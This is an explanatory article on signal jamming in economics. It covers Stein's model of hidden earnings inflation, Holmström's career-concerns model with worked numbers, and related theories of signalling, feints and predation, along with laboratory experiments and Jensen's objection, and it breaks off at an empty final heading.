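# Signal jamming: why agents keep manipulating observers who are not fooled

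## What signal jamming is, and how it differs from signalling, cheap talk and feints

Signal jamming is a term from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It means hidden, costly effort that shifts the evidence others use to judge something, such as a worker's ability, a company's future earnings, or whether a market has room for another seller. Observers expect the effort and allow for it, so they end up with the same estimates they would have had without it. The effort continues because observers would underestimate anyone who stopped.

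Suppose a listed company's ordinary business brings in $100 million this quarter. Its manager plans to sell some of her shares soon, so she wants a high price. By spending less on looking after long-standing clients, she can report $105 million now, at a cost of $6 million in next quarter's earnings. Investors cannot find the manoeuvre in the accounts, but they know how managers in her position behave, so they subtract $5 million from the reported figure. She gains nothing, because the share price ends up where it would have been, less a little for the money the manoeuvre wastes. But if she reported an honest $100 million, investors would still subtract $5 million, because they see only the total, and would treat the quarter as a $95 million one.

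The dollar figures are invented, but the story comes from Stein (1989), *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. Stein described managers as "trapped" by a market they cannot fool, and he compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves everyone worse off than mutual restraint would. It would be better if managers did not inflate earnings and investors did not correct for it, but this cannot last, because once investors stop correcting, a manager can profit by inflating.

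Stein credited two earlier models of the same kind. One was in Bengt Holmström's 1982 essay on managers whose employers infer ability from performance, which the *Review of Economic Studies* republished as Holmström (1999), *Managerial Incentive Problems*. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in it and found the results qualitatively unchanged. The other was in Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, where an established firm cuts into a newcomer's profits to make the newcomer think the market isn't worth staying in.

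### Signals, hidden actions and expectations

A signal is anything an observer can see that varies with something the observer cannot see. In the simplest models it is a sum:

s = θ + a + ε

Here s is the signal (reported earnings), θ is what the observer wants to know (the company's lasting earning power), ε is noise (a good or bad quarter), and a is the amount by which the manager has manipulated the figure. In Stein's model, neither managers nor investors ever observe θ and ε separately, so the manager knows what she did to the accounts but not for certain how good her company is.

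The manipulation has to be a *hidden action*, meaning that the observer sees s but never a. Stein contrasts a new factory, which anyone can identify in the accounts, with money for client coverage, which is mixed in with other operating expenses. If investors could see a, they would subtract whatever the manager had actually done, and doing less of it would not lower their opinion of her. Because they cannot see it, they subtract what they *expect* her to have done, written â. This correction stays the same whatever she does.

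In an *equilibrium*, each party does the best it can given what the others do, so nobody gains by changing course alone. *Rational expectations* means that people's forecasts of one another's behaviour contain no systematic error. In a signal-jamming equilibrium, therefore, â equals a. Investors work this out from the manager's incentives, without ever observing the manipulation. She takes â as fixed when she chooses a, so she cannot win investors' trust simply by stopping.

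### How far a signal moves an estimate

Suppose that before the report arrives investors hold a *prior* belief about θ, a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with mean μ, and that the noise is also normal, with mean zero. Their best estimate after seeing the report is

estimate = μ + λ (s − â − μ)

where the weight λ is

λ = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The term in brackets is the surprise, or how far the corrected signal lies from investors' forecast. λ is the share of the signal's variance that comes from differences between companies, so investors attribute that share of the surprise to the company and the rest to luck in that quarter. If there is no noise, λ is 1 and they believe the corrected signal, but as noise grows λ falls towards 0 and they come to ignore it. λ is the same for every value of the signal under normal distributions but generally not under others,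 which is one reason theorists like the normal case.

Let the prior mean be 100, and let the prior and the noise each have a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10). Then λ = 100/200 = 0.5. A company reports 115, and investors expect a manipulation of 5. The corrected signal is 110, the surprise is 10, and the estimate is 105. If the same manager had not inflated the report, she would have reported 110, and investors would have corrected it to 105 and estimated 102.5. Not inflating would therefore have lowered the estimate by 2.5, which is λ times the manipulation she left out.

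Once investors have used the report, the variance of their remaining error (the residual uncertainty) is the prior variance times (1 − λ), or 50 in this example. It is 50 whether every manager inflates by 5 or none does, provided that investors subtract the right amount, because a shift of known size destroys no information.

### Right on average, and often wrong

Among all the companies that investors estimate at 105, some have a true θ above 105 and some below, but the average is exactly 105. This is because a rational investor's estimate is, by definition, the average θ among the companies that produce the same signal. The same holds for every value of the signal.

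By the *law of iterated expectations*, the average of the estimates over all the signals that might arrive equals the average of the thing estimated. In symbols, E[E(θ | s)] = E(θ). The average estimate across the whole market is therefore 100, and managers cannot raise it with inflation that investors foresee.

Individual estimates are still wrong, typically by about 7 in the example (the square root of 50). The errors also follow a pattern when companies are sorted by true value instead of by estimate. Investors move only halfway from their prior to each corrected report, so companies with a true value of 110 receive an average estimate of 105, and companies at 90 receive 95. Strong companies are therefore right to complain that the market underrates them, even though its estimates are right on average.

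The property also depends on investors having the right prior and the right â. If they expected a manipulation of 3 when managers were adding 5, every estimate would be too high by λ × 2, or 1. Manipulation works against a credulous observer, meaning one that corrects too little or not at all.

### Signalling

Signalling applies when the manipulator already knows the fact that the observer wants to learn. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, workers know their own productivity and employers do not. Some workers produce 1 and others 2, and each unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. Getting the schooling then raises a worker's wage by 1. It would cost the less productive workers 1.5, so they don't enrol, but it costs the more productive workers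 only 0.75, so they do. Employers can therefore tell the two apart even if the schooling teaches them nothing.

Stein's manager has no such private fact to prove. All managers in her position inflate by the same amount, so observers learn nothing about any of them from the inflation. Fudenberg and Tirole distinguished their model from older theories of predation in a similar way. In those theories, the predator cuts prices to signal something about itself, whereas in their model everyone knows the predator's characteristics and the newcomer is uncertain about its own future profits.

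Not everyone uses the term this way. In Rasmusen (1997), *Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing*, an established firm knows whether its market is big enough for two, and a potential rival has to guess from the firm's revenue. To illustrate with figures that fit his conditions, suppose operating costs each firm 10 per period. Two firms take in 12 each in a large market and 8 each in a small one, while a firm on its own takes in 24 or 16. The rival puts the chance of a small market at 60%.

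If an incumbent in a large market takes its full first-period revenue of 24, it reveals that the market is large. The rival enters, and the incumbent's profits over two periods are 14 + 2 = 16. If the incumbent instead holds its revenue down to 16, the figure for a small market, the rival stays out because it expects 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 = −0.4 from entering. The incumbent then earns 6 + 14 = 20 over the two periods.

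Rasmusen called this signal jamming because the rival must rely on distorted data, while noting that in the original models the incumbent does not know the market's size either. Judged by who knows what, it is a form of signalling in which informed players of different kinds deliberately act alike. The difference matters because Stein's investors lose no information to the manipulation, whereas Rasmusen's rival loses all of it and is left with the 60% belief it started with. An informed incumbent, unlike an uninformed one, can also prove that its market is not worth entering. In Rasmusen's model, where small markets are less common and a monopoly is very valuable, a firm in a small market may give up profit by cutting its revenue to a level that no firm in a large market can show.

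### Cheap talk

Now suppose the manager leaves the accounts alone and simply announces that business is excellent. What does the message cost to send? Game theorists call costless messages cheap talk, and when the two sides' interests are directly opposed such messages convey nothing. Hendricks and McAfee (2006), in *Feints*, trace this result to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's work in the 1980s, and the term "babbling" for the uninformative outcome to Joseph Farrell. The reasoning is short. If favourable words moved the listener, every speaker would use them, and then the words would not separate one speaker from another. (Where interests partly coincide, cheap talk can carry some information.)

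Reported earnings always contain θ, however much a manager has added, so there is no babbling equilibrium in which investors ignore them. If investors did ignore them, managers would have no reason to pay to inflate them. The reports would then be uninflated, and investors would gain by reading them again.

### Feints

Hendricks and McAfee define feints as offensive actions meant to deceive a rival about the place or time of the main attack. Their chief example is Operation Fortitude in 1944, when the Allies meant to land at Normandy and wanted the Germans to expect Calais. The Allies invented an army group under George Patton and gave it plywood aircraft, inflatable tanks and heavy coded radio traffic. Nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the landings had begun.

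The question that separates this from signal jamming is whether every manipulator would want to push the observer's belief in the same direction. All managers want their companies to look more profitable. An attacker bound for Normandy wants to appear bound for Calais, and an attacker bound for Calais would want the reverse. (Hendricks and McAfee place Fudenberg and Tirole's predators among those who all want to look alike, as low-cost firms. That sits badly with a model in which everyone already knows the predator's characteristics, but the contrast with feints survives: those predators too all push one way.)

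The direction of manipulation matters because an observer who knows it can correct for it, whereas a defender facing a feint doesn't know which way to correct. In Hendricks and McAfee's model, an attacker divides forces between two targets, and the defender receives one imperfect clue about which target is getting more. When the clue is poor, the attacker always sends more than half to the real target and a little to the diversion. When the clue is good, a small diversion doesn't hide the real target, and using a large diversion every time would fail because the defender would assume the opposite of what the clue indicates. So the attacker randomises, sometimes committing everything to the real target and sometimes less than half. As the clue becomes almost perfect, the defender's best reply approaches three-quarters of its forces at the indicated target and one quarter at the other.

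Hendricks and McAfee conclude that feints have to succeed at least some of the time, or attackers would not spend resources on them. Signal jamming can continue without any successes, because the manager spends resources on it to keep investors from undervaluing her company, even if it has never led any investor to overvalue it.

### Radio jamming

The name invites a comparison with radio that is mostly misleading. A radio jammer transmits noise on an enemy's frequency so that the receiver cannot pick out the message, whereas signal jamming shifts the signal. In the numerical example, investors expect the shift of 5 and can subtract it, so λ stays at 0.5 and the residual uncertainty at 50. If someone instead tripled the noise variance to 300, λ would fall to 0.25 and the residual uncertainty would rise to 75. Investors could not undo that damage by subtraction even if they knew exactly what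 had happened.

Some economists do use the term in the radio sense. In *Predatory Pricing*, a study of antitrust policy, "signal jamming" means an *open* price cut that ruins a newcomer's market test. The newcomer sees the cut but still cannot tell how many customers would buy its product at normal prices. In the study's example, Procter & Gamble began testing its Folger coffee in a few eastern American cities in 1971, and General Foods responded by selling Maxwell House there below average variable cost, in some places for a year or longer. Procter & Gamble took eight years to complete its expansion in the East. The Federal Trade Commission ruled in 1984 that the pricing was lawful because General Foods lacked market power. A *secret* price cut, which the study calls test-market predation, is closer to Stein's hidden shift.

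Some other papers use the term more loosely. In *Jamming a rival's learning* (1995), a firm wants its rival to learn less but takes no hidden action. In Taub (2023), *Signal-jamming in the Frequency Domain*, firms disguise changes in demand that they have privately observed. Mirman, Samuelson and Urbano's *Duopoly Signal Jamming*, by contrast, keeps the narrower sense. Its two firms are equally unsure about demand and cannot see each other's output, and each may vary its own output to influence what the other infers from noisy prices.

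## Career concerns: why effort continues when the market is not fooled

A worker is the easiest case for working out how far an agent pushes its signal and how much that costs. Employers cannot measure her ability directly, so they infer it from what she produces and set her future pay accordingly. Economists call her incentive to perform well now *career concerns*. Like Stein's manager, she does not know for certain what the observers are trying to infer, which here is her own ability.

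### The one-period calculation

Her output this year is the signal s = θ + a + ε, where θ is now her ability, a is her effort and ε is her luck. The *stakes*, k, are what she gains when their estimate rises by one unit. Effort costs her c·a²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last, and c sets how steeply the cost rises.

On average her ability equals the prior mean μ and her luck is zero, so once employers have subtracted the effort they expect, â, their estimate averages μ + λ(a − â). Her expected payoff is therefore

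kμ + kλ(a − â) − c·a²/2

One more unit of effort brings in kλ and costs c·a. She keeps adding effort until the two are equal:

a* = kλ/c

Employers can do the same calculation, so they expect a* and correct for it in full. The worker still bears the cost of the effort:

c·a*²/2 = k²λ²/(2c)

Suppose her wage next year rises one for one with employers' estimate of her, and she values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff today (a discount factor of 0.9), so k = 0.9. Let λ = 0.5, as in the earnings example, and c = 1. Her effort is 0.45 and it costs her 0.101. If she stops, she saves the 0.101, but employers still subtract 0.45 for the effort they expect. Their estimate of her drops by 0.225, and she loses 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025. She ends up 0.101 worse off than if she had continued.

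The table gives her average payoff in each case, measured against making no effort for employers who expect none.

| | Employers expect 0 | Employers expect 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| She exerts 0 | 0 | −0.2025 |
| She exerts 0.45 | +0.101 | −0.101 |

In both columns, her payoff is 0.101 higher if she exerts 0.45 than if she exerts nothing. Her best effort is the same whatever employers expect of her, which is why â does not appear in the formula for a*. She would prefer the top-left cell to the bottom-right one, but she cannot reach it, for the same reason that Stein's managers cannot stop inflating earnings.

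The prior mean μ is also absent from the formula, so a worker whom employers rate poorly exerts as much effort as one they rate highly, provided the employers are equally unsure about both.

Halving c to 0.5 halves the cost of any given amount of effort, but the worker then doubles her effort to 0.9, so her total cost becomes 0.5 × 0.81/2 = 0.2025, twice what it was. She increases her effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, and with a lower c she reaches that point at a higher level of effort. The same result holds if effort costs c·aᵖ/p for any power p above 1, because the total cost is then kλa*/p, which grows with a*. If she could not exceed 0.45 for some physical reason, however, halving c would halve her cost.

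More noise, by contrast, reduces effort. When the noise variance triples, as in the comparison with radio jamming, λ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Effort then halves to 0.225 and its cost falls by three quarters, to 0.025, but the market's estimate of ability becomes less accurate.

### Holmström's model: ability that never changes

Careers last longer than two years, and employers can still see past output. *Managerial Incentive Problems* models a worker whose ability is fixed and unknown to everyone, including her. At the start of each year, employers compete for her and pay a wage in advance equal to the output they expect, which is their estimate of her ability plus the effort they expect. She then chooses her effort, and everyone sees her output. Employers subtract the expected effort from that output and update their estimate of her ability, which they use to set the next year's wage.

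A worker with only one year to work would make no effort, because she is paid before she produces anything. A worker whose ability everyone already knew would also make no effort, however long her career, because her output could not change anyone's opinion of her.

Let the prior and the noise have equal variance. The prior then counts for as much as one year's output. After one year the employers' estimate is the average of two numbers, after two years the average of three, and so on. An extra unit of output in year 1 therefore raises the wage by 1/2 in year 2, by 1/3 in year 3 and by 1/4 in year 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, all these raises together are worth

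0.9/2 + 0.81/3 + 0.729/4 + … = 0.45 + 0.27 + 0.18 + … ≈ 1.56

When effort costs a²/2, the worker's effort equals this sum, which is 1.56 in the first year. The first term, 0.45, is her effort in the one-period case, and the rest comes from the later years in which the same good result still raises her wage.

Holmström's printed formula has an error here, which Heinsalu corrected. The printed sum starts with the current year's wage, but employers paid that wage before she did any work that year. Including it gives effort of 2.56 in the first year and 1.73 in the second. The corrected sum gives 1.56 and 1.23, so effort still declines over the career.

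| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

Effort falls as the record grows because each new result counts for less. The newest result has a weight of 1/2 in the first year and 1/21 in the twentieth, when employers have a good idea of her ability and one more strong year barely changes their estimate. In the limit, effort goes to zero. But Heinsalu adds that some people may find the first few hours of work no burden, and for them effort falls only to the point beyond which more work would be a burden.

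Holmström compared the worker's position to a rat race, in which everyone puts in effort only to avoid falling behind what others expect of them. The comparison fits her motive but can mislead about the result, because each unit of her effort adds a unit to the firm's output. Her wage includes pay for the effort employers expect. The efficient level of effort, at which the last unit costs her as much as it produces, is 1 here. She works more than that in her first three years and less from the fourth year on.

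The efficient level of effort creates a surplus of 0.5 a year (output of 1, less a cost of 0.5). Overwork reduces the surplus by 0.16 in year 1, and underwork reduces it by 0.23 in year 20. On this measure, the model loses more from the experienced worker, whom nobody needs to judge anymore, than from the beginner. Manipulation that produces nothing, such as Stein's inflated earnings, is different because its efficient level is zero, so all of its cost is waste.

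### Ability that drifts

Effort dies out in this model only because employers eventually learn each worker's ability exactly. Holmström therefore let ability change a little every year, by a random amount with an average of zero. Ability can change because skills go out of date, jobs change, or people improve. Employers' earlier observations then become less informative over time, and after some years each year's output removes as much uncertainty about ability as the random changes add.

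The balance fixes the weight λ. Measure all variances in units of the noise variance, and let r be the variance of the yearly drift. If employers' variance before seeing the year's output is V, then λ = V/(V + 1), and the variance left afterwards works out to λ. Drift adds r to that before the next year begins. The situation repeats itself when V = λ + r, which gives

λ² = r(1 − λ)

When drift and noise have equal variance, r is 1 and λ is 0.618. An extra unit of output now raises next year's wage by 0.618. By the year after, fresh evidence has replaced most of its influence and the raise is down to 0.618 × 0.382 = 0.236, then to 0.090, and so on. Adding these up with a discount factor β gives the level at which effort settles:

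a* = βλ / (1 − β(1 − λ))

With β = 0.9, effort settles at 0.85. Employers always need new evidence about the worker, so she keeps working to maintain her reputation. Effort is closer to the efficient level when drift is faster and noise is lower. If the drift variance is a hundredth of the noise variance, λ is about 0.095 and effort settles at 0.46.

The settled level never exceeds the efficient level of 1. Without discounting, the raises of 0.618, 0.236, 0.090 and so on add up to exactly 1, and discounting can only reduce the total. But effort can exceed 1 before it settles. If employers know so little about a newcomer that the variance of their prior is ten times that of the noise, her effort is 1.20 in the first year and 0.90 in the second, before it levels off at 0.85. Holmström thought this pattern of hard-working beginners matched experience, including his own. He also cited a study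 by James Medoff and Katharine Abraham of productivity by age within job categories, which supported the pattern, though he conceded that its evidence was not overwhelmingly strong.

### Fama's claim that reputation is enough

Holmström built the model to examine a claim in Fama (1980), *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*. Employers who cannot observe effort cannot pay for it directly, and the usual remedy is a contract that ties pay to results. Fama argued that managers often need no such contract, because the labour market will later reward or punish them for what they do now.

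In the drifting-ability model, he is right when there is no discounting (β = 1). Each extra unit of output then raises the worker's later wages by a total of 1. She bears the full cost of her effort and eventually receives its full value, so she chooses the efficient amount. This holds for any speed of drift, because λ + λ(1 − λ) + λ(1 − λ)² + … equals 1 for any λ between 0 and 1. Slower drift spreads the same total over more years.

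But the conclusion holds only if the worker values a dollar in ten years as much as a dollar now, employers have already reached the point where learning and drift balance, and ability actually drifts. If ability is fixed and she does not discount, her raises add up to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which has no finite total. Holmström wrote that effort in this case would be zero, but Heinsalu showed that the condition for the worker's best effort has no finite solution, so the comparison with the drifting case is undefined.

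The agent must also be indifferent to risk. Her wage rises and falls with luck each year, and reputation doesn't insure her against that, though a firm could do so by contract.

Efficient effort also requires output to rise linearly with ability. If output instead rises exponentially, as it might in a job where the best people are worth many times the average, an upward drift in ability adds more to next year's output than an equal downward drift takes away. A worker who seems able to produce one more unit this year is therefore expected to produce more than one extra unit next year. With no noise, no discounting and a yearly drift with a variance of 0.25, the return on a unit of effort is 1.13 and the worker overworks by 13%. Holmström expected a similar effect wherever employers give the people they think most talented the jobs where talent matters most, because pay then rises at an increasing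 rate with estimated talent.

Career concerns can distort investment choices as well as effort. Holmström also considered a manager who proposes investments and whose employers judge her talent by whether they succeed. Suppose employers think she is 50% likely to be talented, and a project succeeds 80% of the time under a talented manager and 40% under an untalented one, or 60% overall. Employers will raise their estimate to 67% after a success and lower it to 25% after a failure. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average 50%, so if her pay follows the estimate, proposing the project makes her pay riskier without raising it on average. A risk-averse manager will therefore report that she found no project worth proposing, even if the firm would have profited from one.

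In Holmström's last example, even a manager who does not mind risk avoids investing. She privately knows the project's chance of success if she is talented, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If she is untalented, the chance is 50%. The firm wants her to invest whenever the chance she privately knows is above 50%. Suppose employers assume she does this and again start from a 50% belief that she is talented. They then raise their estimate to 60% after a success and lower it to 33% after a failure. If her private chance is exactly 50%, she can expect an average estimate of 47% if she invests, while the estimate stays at 50% if she doesn't. She benefits from investing only when her private chance is at least 75%. Once employers understand this, they expect more of anyone who invests and judge failure more harshly, which raises the threshold to 87.5%. The process continues until nobody invests.

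Reputation therefore provides only part of the incentive to work, and in the model contracts matter most near retirement. A worker whose effort has settled at 0.85 lowers it to 0.75 when she has two years of wages still to come, 0.56 when she has one, and zero in her last year. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, reasoned that firms should therefore tie pay most closely to results for people close to retirement. They found support for this in the relation between chief executives' pay and their companies' stock-market performance. This is evidence about how firms design pay, and it bears only indirectly on whether younger executives work harder to impress the market or whether the market allows for that effort.

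### Laboratory tests

Career records are poorly suited to testing the mechanism because researchers can hardly ever establish what employers knew when they made their offers. In a laboratory, the researcher controls what employers know.

In *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market* (Irlenbusch and Sliwka, 2003), 112 students at the University of Erfurt played in groups of seven, three as managers and four as firms. The instructions avoided words such as "employer" and "effort". At the start of each of 12 rounds, every manager received a random ability between 0 and 19, which nobody could see. In each of a round's two periods, the firms made wage offers, and each manager could accept one and then choose an effort between 0 and 19 at her own cost. The firm that employed her received her ability plus her effort.

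Before the second period, all firms saw each manager's first-period output, and in some groups they also saw her ability. There was no noise, so in theory a firm that knew how much effort to expect could work out ability exactly, and λ would be 1. The experimenters set the costs so that the twelfth unit of effort cost slightly less than 1 and the thirteenth slightly more. Managers with hidden ability should therefore have chosen 12 in the first period. Managers whose ability firms could see should have chosen 0, because effort could not change any firm's estimate.

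Contrary to the prediction, first-period effort was lower when ability was hidden, averaging 3.54, than when firms could see it, averaging 5.60. In the hidden groups, each extra unit of first-period output raised the second-period wage by about 0.38, and effort fell to 2.52 once no later wage depended on it. But firms that could see ability still paid 0.32 more for each unit of past effort, even though a purely selfish manager would never repeat that effort in the final period.

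Irlenbusch and Sliwka attributed this result to reciprocity. People tend to return a generous wage with more work even when they have nothing further to gain, and firms like to hire people who do so. When firms can see ability and effort separately, a manager can show that she reciprocates. When they see only the total, they might mistake hard work for talent or laziness for bad luck. Managers in the experiment could therefore build reputations for both ability and reciprocity, but hiding ability made it harder to build the one for reciprocity.

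Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, removed the second reputation by having managers choose effort before receiving any offer, so they had no generous wage to repay. They kept the ability range and the effort scale, and ran 12 rounds with 84 students in Bonn and London, again in groups of three managers and four firms. A firm's profit was the manager's ability minus her wage, so effort was worthless to the firm and could only make the manager look more able.

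| | Irlenbusch and Sliwka | Koch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effort benefits the firm | Yes | No |
| Average effort, ability hidden (in theory 12) | 3.54 | 6.96 |
| Average effort, ability visible (in theory 0) | 5.60 | 4.17 |
| Wage gain per unit of effort, ability hidden | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Wage gain per unit of effort, ability visible | 0.32 | 0.02 |

This time managers worked harder in all 12 rounds when firms could not see their ability, and a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. The two experiments differ because, as the last row shows, firms that could see ability no longer paid for effort. The incentive left in the groups where ability was hidden was therefore the one Holmström described.

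Effort averaged 4.17 even in the groups where it could achieve nothing, which Koch and colleagues attribute to mistakes. Effort cannot go below zero, so errors can only push the average up. Managers could easily overlook these errors, because four units of useless effort cost only 1.34 and a manager who wasted effort still usually made a profit on the round. Average effort in these groups fell to about 3 over the session. Mistakes presumably also account for some of the 6.96 in the hidden groups, so the difference of 2.8 between 6.96 and 4.17 is a safer measure of career concerns than 6.96 itself.

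Hidden-ability effort also fell well short of 12. One reason is that 12 is not the only equilibrium in this game. Ability has a lowest and a highest value, so some outputs should never occur, and the theory does not determine what firms would conclude from them. Any effort from 0 to 12 can be an equilibrium, depending on what firms would conclude. The prediction narrows to 12 only if firms always take an output below the expected range as a sign of the lowest ability and one above it as a sign of the highest. Holmström's bell-shaped distributions avoid this problem because they make every output possible.

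A simpler reason is that effort varied across managers, with a standard deviation of 4.89. Firms could not see each manager's effort and so could not subtract it exactly, which made the variation noise in their estimates of ability. Ability had a variance of 33 and effort a variance of about 24, so a firm that knew both figures would have raised its estimate by 33/(33 + 24), or about 0.58, for each extra unit of output. At that weight, a manager gains from the sixth unit of effort, which costs 0.53, but not from the seventh, which costs 0.59. Managers' effort was close to six. Firms' actual offers rose by less than 0.58 for each extra unit of output, and against those offers the most profitable effort was 5.

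On average, firms appear to have corrected for managers' effort. After the eighth round, Koch and colleagues asked each firm what ability it would expect, on average, behind every possible output. The average answers were close enough to managers' true abilities that the difference could easily be chance. Managers also came close when asked to guess the firms' answers. Individual firms were less accurate. When asked directly about effort after the experiment, firms guessed an average of 9.38, well above the true figure.

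Firms also lost money despite being right on average, because a manager takes the highest offer, which tends to come from the firm that has overestimated her most. Auction researchers call this the winner's curse. In the first six rounds, 77% of the offers that managers accepted lost money for the firm. In the last six rounds, 36% did, and firms' average profits were close to zero. Firms in the hidden-ability groups thus began somewhat credulous and learned not to be, partly by reasoning and partly from their losses.

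Managers whose ability was hidden from firms earned more than the theory predicts. If they had all chosen 12 and firms had corrected perfectly, each would have earned about 2.7 a round, compared with 9.5 for managers whose ability firms could see. In fact the two groups earned 10.8 and 9.9 respectively, a difference small enough to be chance. The managers with hidden ability had spent less than predicted on looking able, and the firms that overbid for them covered the cost.

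## Inflated earnings and predatory prices: manipulation that destroys value

Inflating earnings, unlike a worker's extra effort, produces nothing of value, and next year's shareholders bear the cost. Price cuts that an established firm makes to discourage a newcomer fall somewhere in between, because customers benefit from the low prices while both firms lose money.

### Borrowing from next year's earnings

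Stein starts from a company's natural earnings, meaning what it would report if nobody inflated earnings. They have a permanent part, which drifts up or down by a random amount each year without reverting, and a transitory part, which is one year's luck. Holmström's model of a worker with drifting ability has the same structure, so investors put the same weight on the newest result. Stein calls this weight α, where the previous section used λ. It is 0.5 when the yearly drift has half the variance of the luck.

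Each year the manager can secretly raise reported earnings by b. To do so she sells assets too early or skips spending that would have paid off, and the company earns c(b) less the next year. The first dollar comes from projects that would have earned only r, the yearly return shareholders require, so giving it up costs 1 + r and does no harm. Later dollars come from better and better projects. Hence

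reported earnings = natural earnings + b (this year's) − c(b) (for last year's b)

The company pays out everything it earns. The manager then sells a fraction π of her shares at the market price and keeps the rest. To keep the sums simple, let her own the whole company before the sale. If she borrows one more dollar, this year's payout rises by 1. Investors cannot see b, so they raise their estimate of permanent earnings by α. A dollar a year for ever is worth 1/r, so the market price rises by α/r, and she collects that on the fraction she sells. Next year's payout falls by c′(b), the cost of the last dollar borrowed. She bears this cost a year later, and only on the shares she kept. She stops borrowing when

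1 + πα/r = (1 − π) · c′(b) / (1 + r)

which rearranges to Stein's result:

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] · [1 + πα/r]

Let r = 0.10, π = 0.05 and α = 0.5. One more dollar of hidden borrowing raises the price by $5, and she sells 5% of the company, so she gains $0.25 on top of the dollar. Setting 1.25 equal to 0.95 × c′/1.10 gives c′ ≈ 1.45. She therefore gives up about $1.45 next year for the last dollar she reports now, but shareholders would want her to stop at $1.10. Equivalently, she turns down any hidden investment that returns less than about 45%, although any that returns more than 10% is worth making.

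The table gives the same figure for other values, with r still at 0.10.

| Fraction of shares sold | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5% | 1.22 | 1.45 | 1.68 |
| 20% | 1.65 | 2.75 | 3.85 |

The bottom row is implausible for real companies, because a manager that desperate would probably run out of hidden spending to cut before she reached that level.

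The cost of the last dollar also overstates the total damage. Suppose natural earnings are $100 million and each further million borrowed costs $70,000 more than the one before. She then borrows about $5 million a year and repays $6.4 million for the year before. The company reports $98.6 million, less than it would report if nobody inflated earnings. Investors know this and add back $1.4 million to get $100 million. The waste is what she repays beyond the principal and 10% interest, about $0.9 million a year.

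If she stopped, the company would report $93.6 million in the first year, because last year's borrowing would still come due. Investors would add back $1.4 million as usual and conclude that natural earnings had been $95 million. Their estimate of permanent earnings would drop by $2.5 million, and the company's price would fall by $25 million from about $986 million.

The year after, she has no borrowing to repay and reports 100. Investors add back their 1.4 and start to think slightly too well of her. Stein's formula leaves out these later prices. His manager acts each year as if she will sell some shares now and hold the rest forever, but she sells again the next year. Stein called this a slight problem of consistency, suggested that a succession of managers would remove it, and said that it was not responsible for his main results.

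The numbers change a lot, though, if the same manager sells 5% of her remaining shares every year and looks ahead. A dollar borrowed at a cost of $1.16 raises this year's price by $5, then lowers next year's by $3.29, the following year's by $1.64, and so on. Once she allows for the delay and her shrinking holding, these losses exactly cancel the gain. She therefore stops inflating when the cost of borrowing another dollar reaches (1 + r)/(1 − π), which is 1.16 whatever the value of α. She still inflates a little, because the buyers of her shares bear some of next year's cost. The figure of 1.45 fits a manager who expects one big sale, such as a takeover or a share issue, much better than one who sells a few shares every year.

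### Jensen's objection

Stein was arguing against the economist Michael Jensen, who claimed in 1986 that such behaviour should be rare among managers who care about their share price. He reasoned that nobody can systematically fool an efficient market, so a manager who damages her company's long-run value only lowers its share price. Jensen attributed short-sighted decisions to managers who hold little stock and whose pay depends on accounting earnings, or who misunderstand what moves share prices.

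Stein agreed that the market is not fooled but argued that managers still have a reason to inflate earnings. A manager takes investors' correction as fixed, so inflating earnings still raises her firm's stock price. The problem gets worse as managers care more about today's price, as moving down a column of the table shows.

Jensen's argument holds where investors can see the sacrifice, as when a company cancels a factory. The disagreement is therefore about how much valuable spending investors cannot see among ordinary expenses, which is hard to measure. Accounts record plant and equipment best, and Stein pointed out that managers have the least reason to sacrifice those investments.

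His comparison with the prisoner's dilemma fits the manager better than it fits the investors. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. This is true of the manager, since with the figures above, borrowing $5 million is worth about $0.7 million to her in today's money whether or not investors expect it. Investors, however, want accurate estimates and would gladly stop correcting reported earnings if managers stopped inflating them. Managers lack a way to commit visibly to not inflating earnings, and investors would not need to promise anything in return.

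Jensen also cited a 1985 finding by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella that share prices, except in the oil industry, rose when companies announced more investment. He concluded that the market was not short-sighted and that managers therefore had no reason to hold investment back. In Stein's model the market is not short-sighted either, but managers still have a reason to underinvest. If possible projects return anything from 0 to 60%, all equally likely, managers who accept everything above 10% announce projects that return 35% on average, and managers who insist on at least 45% announce projects that return about 52%. On $100 million invested for a year, the first kind of announcement adds about $23 million to the company's value and the second about $39 million. Share prices rise more on each announcement when managers underinvest, because only excellent projects are approved.

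Jensen's other example was young companies such as Genentech, which had high share prices while investing heavily and losing money. Stein replied that current earnings are a poor guide to the future of a firm whose main product does not exist yet, so α is close to zero and managers gain little from inflating them. A money manager told him that analysts of such firms joke, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Older companies with steadier businesses have a higher α, so their managers should feel more pressure to inflate earnings.

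Stein's own example is Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to buy stakes in young technology firms. Those firms' losses did not appear in Analog's income statement, so Analog had no reason to cut their funding to improve its reported earnings. In 1985 a change in accounting rules forced Analog to include the losses, and over the next three years these "venture expenses" averaged 18% of profits. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's in-house research budget kept growing. This is a single company, and Stein offered it only as suggestive evidence. Analog also listed the venture expenses on a separate line, where investors could have recognised them as investment, so the model doesn't obviously predict so large a fall.

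### What financial executives admit to

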